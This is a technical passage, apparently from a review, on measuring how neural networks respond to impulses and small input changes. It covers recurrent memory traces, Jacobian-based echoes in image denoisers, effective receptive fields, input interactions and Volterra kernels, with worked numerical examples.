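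Wei and colleagues also disturbed the film features for a single step. In the brain regions that responded most, the predicted signal peaked about 3 seconds later and fell slightly below zero after about 13 seconds. Part of this delay comes from the model's input window, which covers five steps of film, so a late response alone does not show that the hidden state stored the input.

Some traces have no fixed halving time. *Input anticipating critical reservoirs show power law forgetting of unexpected input events* (2014) describes an eight-neuron recurrent network that had learned an input pattern alternating between 1 and −1. A single −1 that broke this pattern left a difference that shrank as a power of time and was still detectable after hundreds of steps. If a trace shrinks in proportion to 1/t, for example, it halves between steps 10 and 20 but needs another 20 steps to halve again.

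### Gates that change how long a trace lasts

Because an LSTM's gates depend on its input, an impulse can alter the rate at which the network forgets. With F for the forget gate in the undisturbed run, F′ for the same gate in the disturbed run and Δ for the difference between runs, the rule cₜ = Fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ gives

Δcₜ = F′ₜ·Δcₜ₋₁ + (F′ₜ − Fₜ)·cₜ₋₁ + Δ(iₜ·gₜ)

The first term is the part of the earlier trace that survives. The second is the change in how much of its undisturbed memory the cell keeps, and the third is the change in what it writes. Suppose the cell holds 2 and its forget gate is normally 0.95. If an impulse lowers the gate to 0.5 for one step, the cell keeps 1.0 instead of 1.9, a response of −0.9 even if the impulse writes nothing new. If the cell had been empty, the same gate change would have produced no response. A probe that starts with an empty memory can therefore miss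 an input whose main effect is to erase memory.

The impulse can also change how long its own effect lasts. It changes the hidden state, which the network uses to compute the next step's gates, so F′ can differ from F long after the input has returned to its baseline. The effects of two impulses of different sizes may therefore last for different lengths of time.

*Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives the characteristic timescale of a forget gate with constant value f as 1/(1 − f), which is 10 steps for f = 0.9 and 100 for f = 0.99. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates each unit's timescale from its average forget gate value on test sequences. This average can mislead because an impulse's direct trace in the cell is multiplied by each gate value in turn. A gate that is 1 for 99 steps and 0 for one averages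 0.99, but the single zero erases the whole trace. Following an impulse through the actual sequence would reveal this erasure.

Newer recurrent designs have the same feature. Mamba, an architecture used in some recent language models, computes a step size Δₜ from each input. At every step, a trace in the state is multiplied by a factor of the form exp(−a·Δₜ), where a is a positive decay rate. When Δₜ = 0, the state does not change. *Sessa* (2026) proves that if the model cannot keep its step size near zero over long intervals, the influence of an input falls exponentially with distance. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), which studied Falcon Mamba 7B and a smaller model, reports that repeated or periodic inputs can shift the step size and speed up forgetting.

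### Traces that the output does not show

The output has no response at step t if C·δhₜ = 0, even when δhₜ is large. The trace may still reach the output later. For example, a network may have two hidden values, where the first copies the input, the second copies the first with a delay of one step, and the output depends only on the second. An impulse then changes the hidden state immediately and the output one step later. A trace that has little direct effect on the output can also change the network's response to later inputs.

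Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found traces of this last kind in a gated recurrent unit network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. The network stored its running estimate of sentiment as a position along a line of near-resting states. They gave it a single word, such as "not" or "extremely", followed by padding symbols. The word pushed the hidden state away from the line, and it returned over 5 to 10 steps. Along the two main directions of this displacement, the average decay times were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

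These directions were perpendicular to the line, but the displacement changed the input Jacobian while it lasted. After "not", positive words raised the prediction less and negative words lowered it less. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the displacement at every step, the network could no longer handle context but could still add up positive and negative words. This intervention is stronger evidence than the impulse response alone, because it shows that the network uses the displacement.

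The effect of emotional words on the prediction, by contrast, was large at first and then shrank over about 50 tokens to a steady level. A tester who read the output immediately after the impulse would have overestimated the lasting effect. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes an extreme case, although there the disturbance went directly into the hidden state rather than through the input. In one network trained to produce a sine wave, a push along the output weights immediately moved the output to about 80, but the network later returned to the same wave.

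Networks with matching outputs can also have different hidden traces. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained 64-unit networks to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. They then changed the weights step by step while keeping the outputs almost the same. The original networks stored each memory as a resting state, but in one altered network the hidden state kept drifting between pulses, mainly in directions that don't affect the output.

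Huang and colleagues used pulses unlike those in training to compare an original network with three altered versions, all at least 99% accurate on familiar inputs. Weak pulses reduced the accuracy of two altered networks before that of the original. Strong pulses harmed only one of them. When pulses were rare and the networks had to remember across long gaps, another altered network failed first.

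The size of a hidden response also does not show whether the network can tell one input from another. In the linear rule with 0.9, an impulse of 1 at the previous step and an impulse of 0.9 now leave the same state, so no later computation can distinguish them. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, generalise this by placing the Jacobians of the current state with respect to every past input side by side in one matrix. If the network has d hidden values, this matrix has at most d independent directions. Dobson and Ragni count the directions that carry most of the response with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

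Dobson and Ragni ran networks with 200 hidden units for 100 steps. In an untrained network whose recurrent matrix preserved vector lengths, the responses to early and late inputs stayed similar in size, but the stable rank levelled off well below 200 as the responses increasingly pointed in the same direction. A network designed to keep each step's input in a separate block of hidden values solved two memory tasks that the length-preserving network failed, but it could not solve one of them with tanh units.

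### From layers to single cells

Sathish and Sheet measured the redundancy they reported in the enlarged LeNet-5 by computing the normalised cross-correlation between every two impulse responses in a layer. They kept the highest value for each pair, so the six filters in the first layer of LeNet-5 gave a 6 × 6 table. They also noted that two convolutions in a row give the same result in either order, so different routes through a network can end in similar responses.

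Sathish and Sheet's second test used real digits. They shuffled one channel of the first layer's output across images, or shuffled the pixels within it, and measured how much the next layer's output and the network's accuracy changed. The larger network's accuracy barely changed, whichever channel they shuffled. This supports the claim that the larger network has spare channels. It doesn't show that the filters with correlated impulse responses are the spare ones, because normalised correlation ignores differences in strength, and two filters that respond similarly to an impulse may respond differently to a digit. They did not test this by removing one filter of a correlated pair.

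Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, tested individual LSTM cells with step and sine-wave inputs instead of impulses. They took each cell out of a trained network, keeping only its input and recurrent weights. The step input was 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second. For the step response, they measured the change in output and the settling time, which is how long the output took to come within a 90% window of its final value. For the sine-wave response, they measured the amplitude, main frequency and correlation with the input.

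In a linear time-invariant system, the step response is the running total of the impulse response, so each can be computed from the other. For the rule with 0.9, the step response is 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, rising towards 10, and its successive differences give the impulse response 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. This conversion doesn't work for an LSTM cell, because its gates behave differently under a lasting input than under a brief one.

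The networks had between 32 and 320 cells. To test whether a cell's response predicted its importance, Hasani and colleagues removed cells one at a time from networks of 128 cells and measured the increase in error. The table gives the mean and spread of two metrics for these networks, with the outcome of the removals.

| Dataset | Settling time | Change in output | Effect of removing cells |
|---|---|---|---|
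| Handwritten digits, read as 784 pixels in sequence | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | Strongly responding cells mattered more |
| S&P 500 share prices | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | Cells with extreme responses mattered more |
| CO₂ at Mauna Loa | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | Strongly responding cells mattered more |
| Protein structure | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | About the same error whichever cell they removed |

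The protein result is the least convincing. Hasani and colleagues take it to confirm that the cells contribute equally, but the cells' changes in output varied almost as widely as in the digit network, where cells with strong responses did matter more. A large response therefore predicted a cell's importance on some datasets but not on this one. They also describe the protein network's cells as the fastest, although their mean settling time is the longest of the four networks. As network size increased, the amplitude of the sine response fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of cells. Settling times stayed fairly constant except in the protein network, which was heavily overfitting.

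Isolating a cell removes everything it receives from the others, including their influence on its gates. Consider two units that have no connection to themselves but pass 0.9 of their values to each other at every step. Each loses an impulse after one step when isolated, but when connected they pass it back and forth, and it takes 6.6 steps to halve, as in the single unit with 0.9. An isolated cell's settling time can therefore differ greatly from how long the whole network retains an input.

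### Units the input can move and units that move the output

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, keeps the network whole and separates two properties of each hidden unit. The method, which comes from control theory, collects all the hidden activations of a feedforward network in one list h and linearises around a given input:

δh ≈ B·δx  and  δy ≈ C·δh

The columns of B are the hidden responses to infinitesimal impulses, divided by their amplitude. The columns of C describe how the output responds to a small change in each hidden unit. From these Moon forms two matrices called Gramians:

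W_C = B·Bᵀ  and  W_O = Cᵀ·C

The ith diagonal entry of W_C is the sum of the squared derivatives of unit i with respect to the inputs. It measures controllability, or how easily the inputs can change the unit. The corresponding entry of W_O measures observability, or how strongly the unit affects the output.

In the example network, the two ReLUs enter the output with weights 2 and 3, so their observabilities are 4 and 9. At the all-zero baseline both are off and have a controllability of 0, because no small impulse can move them, although the output would respond if they moved. At (1, 0, 1) their controllabilities are 1 and 2. In Moon's larger worked example, which has two inputs, two layers of three hidden units and two outputs, controllability and observability differ less sharply. In the second hidden layer, the inputs move unit 2 more easily than unit 3 (controllability 0.059 versus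 0.020), but the outputs are more sensitive to unit 3 (observability 0.172 versus 0.082).

An impulse can fail to reach the output even when hidden units have high controllability and observability. Suppose one input raises two units equally and the output subtracts one from the other. Each unit has a controllability and an observability of 1, but their effects cancel. Hankel singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_C·W_O, account for this cancellation and are all zero here. In Moon's setting, they equal the singular values of C·B, the Jacobian from input to output. In another small example, with one input and one output, the only nonzero value is 0.288, the size of the output's slope. The values therefore add no information about the input–output relation beyond what the Jacobian provides, and the method's contribution is to separate that relation by hidden unit.

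Moon also combines the values into an importance score for each unit, but this score is less reliable. C includes only direct effects on the output, so every unit before the last hidden layer gets an observability of zero. A first-layer unit still ranks highest in the example with one input and one output, because with a single input the score depends only on controllability. A unit could therefore rank highest even if later layers cancelled its effect. Taking the derivative of the output with respect to each unit through all the later layers would properly measure the observability of earlier units.

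The results apply only near the chosen input. When Moon moved the larger network from (0.3, −0.2) to (−2, −2), where its activation functions are flatter, the largest Hankel singular value fell from 0.198 to 0.060. The method also leaves out time. Control theory defines the controllability Gramian of a linear recurrent system by

W_C = A·W_C·Aᵀ + B·Bᵀ

and Moon sets A to zero because a feedforward network has no recurrence. For the rule hₜ = 0.9·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, the full equation gives 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3, which is the sum of the squared trace over all later steps. Setting A to zero gives 1, the value for a unit that forgets its input immediately. A tester would need the full equation to apply the method to a recurrent network, an extension that Moon leaves to future work.

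## Impulse responses around a real input

The example network's responses to unit impulses from an all-zero baseline are (1, 1, 0), which matches the intended rule y = x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 0, 1), however, the network returns 4 where the rule gives 1, and a small change in x₃, which the network should ignore, changes the output by three times as much. Real inputs are seldom all zeros, so a tester also needs to measure responses around the inputs the network will receive in use.

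The response differs from input to input because each input switches on a different set of ReLUs. As long as that set stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, write this for an input y as

f(y) = A_y·y + b_y

where A_y is the Jacobian at y and b_y is a constant that they call the net bias. Both depend on which ReLUs are on, and therefore on y. The example network has two ReLUs and so four possible patterns:

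| Input | ReLUs that are on | Slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Neither | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | First | 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2) | Second | 3, 1, 3 | −3 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Both | 5, 1, 3 | −4 | 4 |

Only x₂ has the same slope everywhere, because it reaches the output without passing through a ReLU. The number of possible patterns of active ReLUs doubles with each added ReLU, so two photographs are unlikely to produce the same pattern in a large network.

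### How the neural echo works

The idea of sending an impulse through a filter that has already adapted to an image is older than its use on neural networks. In 2001, Dam and Nielsen applied it to nonlinear diffusion filters, which smooth an image in many small steps and can smooth less across edges. The image determines the smoothing weights at each step, but with those weights fixed, the step is an ordinary matrix multiplication. A unit impulse sent through the same matrices shows how the filter spreads the brightness of one pixel, and Dam and Nielsen called the result a diffusion echo. Gaa and colleagues generalised it to a filter echo, which exists for any filter that they can write as a matrix times the image. Wang and colleagues added a constant term to cover neural networks:

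u = S(f)·f + b

In this formula, f is the input image as a list of pixel values, not the network. The output is u, the matrix S(f) holds the weights that apply to this image, and b is the offset. Column i of S is the source echo of input pixel i and shows where that pixel's value goes. Row j is the drain echo of output pixel j and shows where its value came from. The output is exactly the sum of the source echoes, each multiplied by its pixel's value, plus b. The example network has a single output, so at (1, 0, 1) its three source echoes are the numbers 5, 1 and 3, and its only drain echo is the row (5, 1, 3).

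Wang and colleagues explain the computation with DnCNN, a convolutional network that estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it. For a simplified version without additive constants, the source echo of pixel i takes five steps:

1. Start with two signals, the real image and a unit impulse at pixel i.
2. Apply the first layer's convolution to both.
3. Note where the image signal is positive, since those ReLUs are on. Set all other positions to zero in both signals, whatever values the impulse signal has there.
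4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further layer, ending with a convolution that has no ReLU.
5. Subtract each result from the signal it started as. The image signal gives the denoised image, and the impulse signal gives the source echo.

The third step keeps the ReLU pattern set by the image fixed. If the ReLUs reacted to the impulse signal instead, the procedure would measure the response from an all-zero baseline, and the image would have no influence. For a drain echo, the tester places the impulse at an output pixel and goes through the layers in reverse order. This requires running the image first and storing the pattern, whereas source echoes can be computed alongside the image.

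The full DnCNN also has biases and batch normalisation. At inference, batch normalisation multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. The multipliers belong in S. The added constants do not, because the sum over all pixels would then count them once per pixel. Wang and colleagues therefore set every constant to zero when they compute echoes, and find b in a separate pass that starts from the first layer's bias and includes the constants of all later layers. In the example network at (1, 0, 1), an impulse at x₁ gives 2·1 + 3·1 = 5. The constants inside the two ReLUs, −0.5 and −1, give 2·(−0.5) + 3·(−1) = −4. Echoes and offset together reproduce the output:

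5·1 + 1·0 + 3·1 − 4 = 4

The offset b can itself reveal a fault. Mohan and colleagues trained DnCNN on limited ranges of noise and found that b stayed small within the training range but grew sharply beyond it, where the network also denoised much worse. They then removed all additive constants from the architecture, which makes b zero, so the echoes account for the whole output. One such network, trained on noise with standard deviations up to 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, still performed well at 90. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a network built on the same principle, in which batch normalisation rescales values without adding a constant.

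A complete set of echoes takes a lot of memory, because S has one entry for every pair of an input pixel and an output pixel. Gaa and colleagues calculate that a 256-by-256-pixel image needs about 16 gigabytes. For classical filters, they reduced the memory needed by a factor of 20 to 100 with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the strongest patterns in S. A tester who needs only a few echoes can compute them one at a time.

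### Frozen patterns and finite impulses

A frozen echo differs from a finite impulse response around the same input, for which the tester changes one position and runs the network again, so that every ReLU can switch. The change can be a fixed amount or a reset to a neutral value such as zero. (Clamping, which holds a variable at a fixed value throughout a real series, applies such a reset at every time step.) At (1, 0, 1) the two methods give:

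| Input | Frozen slope | Slope times value | Fall in output after a reset to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Resetting x₁ lowers the output from 4 to 0, but the frozen pattern predicts a fall of 5, to −1. The discrepancy comes from the first ReLU, which switches off when x₁ drops below 0.5. Its contribution falls from 1 to 0, while the frozen pattern extends it linearly to −1. The second ReLU contributes a fall of 3 in both cases. The two methods agree if x₁ stays above 0.5, so raising it from 1 to 2 raises the output by 5 in both. The discrepancy grows with larger reductions. If x₁ falls to −1, the output falls by 4, but the frozen pattern predicts a fall of 10.

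Both numbers are correct, but for different purposes. The slope of 5 describes small changes and shows how the network computed 4 with this pattern. The tester needs the reset to find out what the network would have returned with x₁ at zero. The reset can also miss a dependency. It gives 0 for x₂ because x₂ is already at zero, although adding 1 to x₂ would raise the output by 1.

For a ReLU, the frozen slope is also the derivative, so S is the Jacobian. Wang and colleagues use this to describe two older techniques within their framework. A saliency map is a drain echo because it shows the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel. Adversarial attacks make small changes to an input to alter its classification. The source echoes, which are the columns of the Jacobian, describe the effect of changing each pixel.

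The equivalence fails for smoother functions. Many language models use Swish, which multiplies a value x by a gate, sigmoid(x), that lies between 0 and 1. At x = 1, the gate and the output are both 0.731. Freezing the gate gives a slope of 0.731, which reproduces the output exactly without an offset. The derivative is 0.928 because changing x also changes the gate. If x rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.094, compared with estimates of 0.093 from the derivative and 0.073 from the frozen gate.

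Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied freezing to whole language models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. These models are transformers, in which each position takes a weighted sum of information from other positions, using weights, called attention, that the model computes from the input. Golden froze the attention weights, the gates and the scale factors in the normalisation layers. The resulting matrices, multiplied by the input embeddings, reproduced the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic, but the ordinary Jacobian did not. Wang and colleagues state that their framework covers transformers but test only DnCNN, so Golden's result usefully supports their claim.

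The frozen matrix can reproduce the output exactly and still fail to predict the response to an impulse. Golden notes that it holds only at the exact input where it was computed and would be extremely different a short distance away. There can also be several such matrices. For the function x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), freezing x₁ gives the slopes (0, 2), and freezing x₂ gives (3, 0). Both reproduce the output of 6, but each has a zero slope for an input that affects the output. Frozen attention carries the same risk. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, the frozen matrix shows no effect for it, but a tester can detect the effect by changing the word and running the model again.

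### Echoes from image denoisers

Wang and colleagues tested the neural echo on a 17-layer DnCNN. They trained it for 60 epochs on small patches from 400 photographs, after converting every patch to pure black and white. The training noise had a standard deviation of 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The test image was a synthetic black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels with the same level of noise. For comparison, they used a bilateral filter, a classical method that replaces each pixel with an average weighted towards nearby pixels and pixels of similar brightness. They tuned the filter's distance and brightness settings to minimise the error.

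The network's mean squared error was 2.08 and the filter's was 15.46. Before filtering, noise of this strength gives a mean squared error of 225 on average, so both methods removed most of it. The published picture shows one source echo for each method, at the same pixel. In both, the pixel's value spread mainly to pixels of similar brightness, including some in separate parts of the image. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to weight pixels by distance and brightness, as the bilateral filter does by design.

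One echo is weak evidence for that conclusion. It shows exactly how the network used the value of one pixel in one image, but the network may treat other pixels differently. An image of this size has only 1,024 source echoes, few enough to compute and summarise in full. The test image also has just two brightness levels underneath the noise, so it can hardly show how the weights change as the difference in brightness grows. The picture scales each echo to its own maximum, which hides its absolute size, and it omits the offset. The network's lower error does not establish the conclusion either, since the network had trained on black-and-white images and could exploit that in ways a filter with two settings cannot. Wang and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

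Mohan and colleagues had already examined rows of the Jacobian for a DnCNN without additive constants, using a photograph instead of a synthetic image. At three example pixels and three noise levels, the weights in each row summed to one, so each output pixel was a local average. A few weights were negative. The averages covered uniform areas without crossing edges and became wider as the noise increased. Three other architectures gave similar results. This is better evidence that such networks adapt their averaging to the image, though it still rests on selected examples.

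In *JaRS*, Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) show what can be inferred from a larger set of rows. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps and sometimes copy parts of their training images. Each row of the denoiser's Jacobian should sum to about 1 where the model averages nearby pixels, and closer to 0 where it reproduces a stored region, because there it should largely ignore its input. The entry for a pixel's effect on itself cannot distinguish these cases when the average covers many pixels, because that entry is 1/N for an average over N pixels and so is also close to 0.

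To test the prediction, Mahajan and colleagues trained a model on 70,000 face images after pasting a watermark into 10% of them and duplicating 20 others 100 times each. They computed full Jacobians for ten generated images from each of three groups. The median row sum was 0.97 in ordinary images and 0.45 in near-copies of the duplicated images. In images with copied watermarks, it was 0.48 inside the watermark and 0.98 in the newly generated parts around it. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public image generator, the median was 0.88 in ordinary images and 0.41 inside the copied regions of partly copied images.

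This evidence is much stronger than a single echo, because the prediction came from a theory of what copying should do and could be checked against planted watermarks. The separation is imperfect, since plain studio backgrounds in ordinary images can also have low sums, and the method works at intermediate noise levels but not at the final step. It takes little computation. A row sum is the response to a small uniform change in the whole input, so two forward passes per channel give the sums for every pixel without computing any complete row.

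### Effective receptive fields

Reverse-mode differentiation, which works backwards from an output, gives one complete row of the Jacobian at a time, whereas a small forward impulse gives a column. In a convolutional network, the architecture alone determines an output's theoretical receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the effective receptive field, the part that has a non-negligible influence. They measured it by setting the gradient to 1 at the central output and 0 at every other output, then propagating it back to the input.

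Luo and colleagues first worked out the field for a stack of convolutions with equal weights and no ReLUs. Their derivation starts from a Kronecker delta at the output, which each layer spreads over its neighbours on the way back. In one dimension, with weights of 1 over three positions, two layers give

1, 2, 3, 2, 1

Each number counts the paths from that input to the output. After five layers the field is 11 positions wide, and the centre has 51 times the influence of either edge. As layers are added, the profile approaches a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly, so the effective field occupies a shrinking share of the theoretical one.

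Luo and colleagues trained a network with a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels to label the parts of street scenes. Training increased the diameter of its effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150. The architecture therefore limits which inputs can matter, but finding the ones that do requires measuring the trained network.

Like any row of the Jacobian, the field depends on the input. If the ReLU at the chosen output is off, the whole field is zero. Researchers usually average over many inputs for this reason. *VisionHOPE* (2026) compares image networks by adding up the positive activations of four central features at an intermediate stage, backpropagating the sum, and averaging the gradients over 50,000 ImageNet images. It keeps only the positive gradients, so a pixel that only lowers the activations does not appear in the field.

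Gradients that are zero everywhere can also reveal a failed model. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) measured nine models that predict a curve from some of its points. On sawtooth-shaped curves, five returned the average of the data whatever points they received, so their gradients were zero everywhere.

*Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (Lan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses effective receptive fields to check a network against physics. The network imitates a slow simulation of how crystal grains grow in a metal. In the simulation's equations, each point changes according to its immediate surroundings, so a network that had learned the right dependence should not need distant pixels. Lan and colleagues counted the pixels whose gradient exceeded 1% of the largest. On average, these covered the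 area of a circle 12.3 pixels across, or 9.7% of the theoretical 35-by-35 field. Inside grains, the effective field looked nearly the same at every place and time. At grain boundaries, it stretched along the boundary, whose curvature drives the growth.

Two further results make it unlikely that the architecture alone produced this match. Deeper networks had larger theoretical fields, but their effective fields levelled off at a size that depended on how far ahead the network predicted. A second model, which also received the temperature, had larger fields in hotter regions, where boundaries move faster. The 1% threshold could still exclude many weak influences from distant pixels. A field could also be the right size even if the network combined the pixels incorrectly, so it matters that Lan and colleagues separately checked the predicted growth of single grains against a known law.

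The sensitivity field can also reflect correlations in the training data. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found that denoisers trained on varied small photographs relied mainly on nearby pixels. Denoisers trained on centred faces also used distant pixels, for example linking the two eyes. Lukoianov and colleagues could give the field an arbitrary shape by altering the statistics of the training images too slightly for a person to notice.

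The best possible linear denoiser shows why. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1, and the noise added to each also has a variance of 1. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the denoiser multiplies each by 0.5 and gives the other no weight. If their correlation is 0.8, it estimates the first pixel as 0.405 times its own noisy value plus 0.238 times the other's. The second pixel helps because it is correlated with the first, however far apart they are. A tester who finds a distant pixel in a denoiser's drain echo therefore needs to check whether the two pixels are correlated in the training data before calling the dependence an error.

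## What a sensitivity map cannot show

The example network, f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ + 3·max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1), matches its intended rule, y = x₁ + x₂, on the first sensitivity map, but at (1, 0, 1) it returns 4 instead of 1. An ordinary map does not show this error because the error appears when x₁ and x₃ are both high, and the map is made by raising one input at a time.

### Inputs that matter only together

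Two inputs interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. To test a pair, the tester adds both impulses in the same pass and subtracts what each does alone:

Iᵢⱼ = f(x₀ + a·eᵢ + b·eⱼ) − f(x₀ + a·eᵢ) − f(x₀ + b·eⱼ) + f(x₀)

For x₁ and x₃, with both amplitudes at 1, the difference is 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3. It is 0 for the other two pairs in the example network. *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System* (Miller, Vildavski and Norcia, 2008) uses the same difference to measure interactions between pulses on two inputs, or between pulses on one input at different times.

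The number of tests grows with the square of the number of inputs, because N positions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A river model with 1,825 positions has 1,664,400 pairs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11.3 billion. A recurrent network needs fewer tests if it starts from a resting state and produces an output at every step, because its response to two impulses then depends on the gap between them and not on their dates. For five weather variables over a year, that leaves about 9,100 combinations of two variables and a gap. A tester who suspects that one input interacts with others can also repeat the ordinary map from a baseline where that input is already raised. Starting from (1, 0, 0), a unit impulse at x₃ gives a response of 3. Testing pairs still misses effects that need three inputs, such as the product x₁·x₂·x₃, and the river model has about a billion triples.

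For binary inputs, the interaction is the change in one input's sensitivity when another input switches on. Herrera Paredes and colleagues measured input sensitivities in their network for plant phosphate and also tested its predictions on real plants. They trained the network on 14 of the 36 possible pairs of bacterial groups. They chose the 25 replacements of one group by another that the network predicted would raise phosphate most, and 23 of them raised it on average. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.42, so the network predicted the direction of a change better than its size. Twelve binary inputs have only 4,096 combinations, few enough to run them all and find interactions of every order.

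Whether two inputs appear to interact also depends on the output scale. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, study models that predict whether a neuron fires, and compute the interaction on the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. Suppose a classifier's log odds are −3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, which contains no interaction. Its probabilities are 0.05 with both inputs off, 0.27 with one on and 0.73 with both on. On the probability scale the inputs appear to interact by 0.73 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.24, but only because the conversion from log odds to probability is nonlinear.

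### Thresholds and saturation

Repeating the map at several amplitudes gives an amplitude sweep. From an all-zero baseline, the example network responds as follows.

| Amplitude | Response at x₁ | Response at x₂ | Response at x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The response at x₁ should equal the amplitude. The only positive amplitude at which the network's response does so is 1, so the agreement in the first map was a coincidence. The sweep also reveals the dependence on x₃ without a second impulse, because an amplitude of 2 is enough to switch on the second ReLU. A zero response at one amplitude therefore does not prove that the network ignores an input.

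A finer sweep locates the thresholds. The response at x₁ has a slope of 0 up to an amplitude of 0.5, a slope of 2 from 0.5 to 1, and a slope of 5 above 1. A sweep over K amplitudes takes K·N + 1 passes, or 36,501 for the river model with 20 amplitudes.

Saturation produces small responses because the input has already had nearly all the effect it can have. For f(x) = tanh(x) at a baseline of 3, an impulse of +1 raises the output by 0.004, while an impulse of −3 lowers it by 0.995. A tester needs negative impulses or a lower baseline to see the dependence. Saturation can also limit the whole output. An LSTM's hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so a river-flow network that outputs a weighted sum of them cannot predict a flow above a fixed limit, however much rain the tester adds.

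Sweeps are impossible for inputs that are always 0 or 1. As Safaai and Sabatini point out, any function of such an input can be written as a straight line, f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]·x, because a line fits any two points. If engineers have reduced daily rainfall to "wet" or "dry", no probe of the network can show whether the river responds to rain only above some amount.

Even a complete sweep covers only one setting of the other inputs. To establish that the output is independent of an input, the tester would have to show that varying that input leaves the output unchanged at every setting of the others, and testing even ten levels for each of N inputs takes 10ᴺ passes. Sometimes the tester can establish independence from the weights instead, for instance if every weight leading out of the input is zero.

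### Which terms a single impulse can reach

The Volterra series gives a general account of what single impulses miss. It extends convolution to nonlinear systems by adding products of past inputs:

y[n] = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i)·x[n − i] + Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ h₂(i, j)·x[n − i]·x[n − j] + …

The weighting functions h₁, h₂ and so on are called kernels. In a linear system, h₁ is the impulse response and the higher kernels are zero. Miller and colleagues explain that the series assumes the system does not change over time, and that practical versions also assume a limited memory and a highest order of interaction. Lim's series for noisy recurrent networks is of this type.

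A single impulse of amplitude a makes every product of inputs from two different times zero. After k steps, only the terms with equal delays contribute to its response:

a·h₁(k) + a²·h₂(k, k) + a³·h₃(k, k, k) + …

These are the diagonal terms of the kernels. One amplitude gives only their sum, but k different nonzero amplitudes give enough equations to separate k terms. No number of amplitudes reveals the off-diagonal terms. Take the system

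y[n] = x[n] + 0.5·x[n]² + 2·x[n]·x[n − 1]

Impulses of 1 and 2 produce immediate responses of 1.5 and 4, and a tester can recover the coefficients 1 and 0.5 from them. The coefficient 2 does not affect either response. Two unit impulses on consecutive steps reveal it, because the second output is then 3.5 instead of 1.5.

More generally, if an impulse of amplitude b arrives m steps before one of amplitude a, the interaction k steps after the second impulse is

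a·b·[h₂(k, k + m) + a·h₃(k, k, k + m) + b·h₃(k, k + m, k + m) + …]

Each gap m gives one line of h₂ parallel to its diagonal. A complete description needs every gap, several amplitudes, and larger groups of impulses for the higher kernels. Miller and colleagues estimate that a kernel of order n has about Tⁿ/n! entries for a memory of T steps. For one input and a memory of 365 days, that is about 66,600 entries at second order and 8.1 million at third. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) gives this growth as the main reason engineers have few methods for measuring the kernels, most of them for systems with short memories. Miller and colleagues note that much of the time in impulse experiments is spent waiting for the physical system's memory to clear. A tester can avoid this wait with a network by resetting it immediately.

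A truncated Volterra series is a polynomial, and polynomials describe thresholds badly. Miller and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 9 to a steep S-shaped curve. The fit was quite accurate over the middle of the range but diverged sharply near the edges. The same happens if a tester fits a cubic with no constant term to the example network's responses at x₁, which were 0, 1 and 6. The cubic matches those three responses exactly, but it predicts 16.25 at an amplitude of 3, where the network's response is 11, and 1.75 at −1, where the response is 0.

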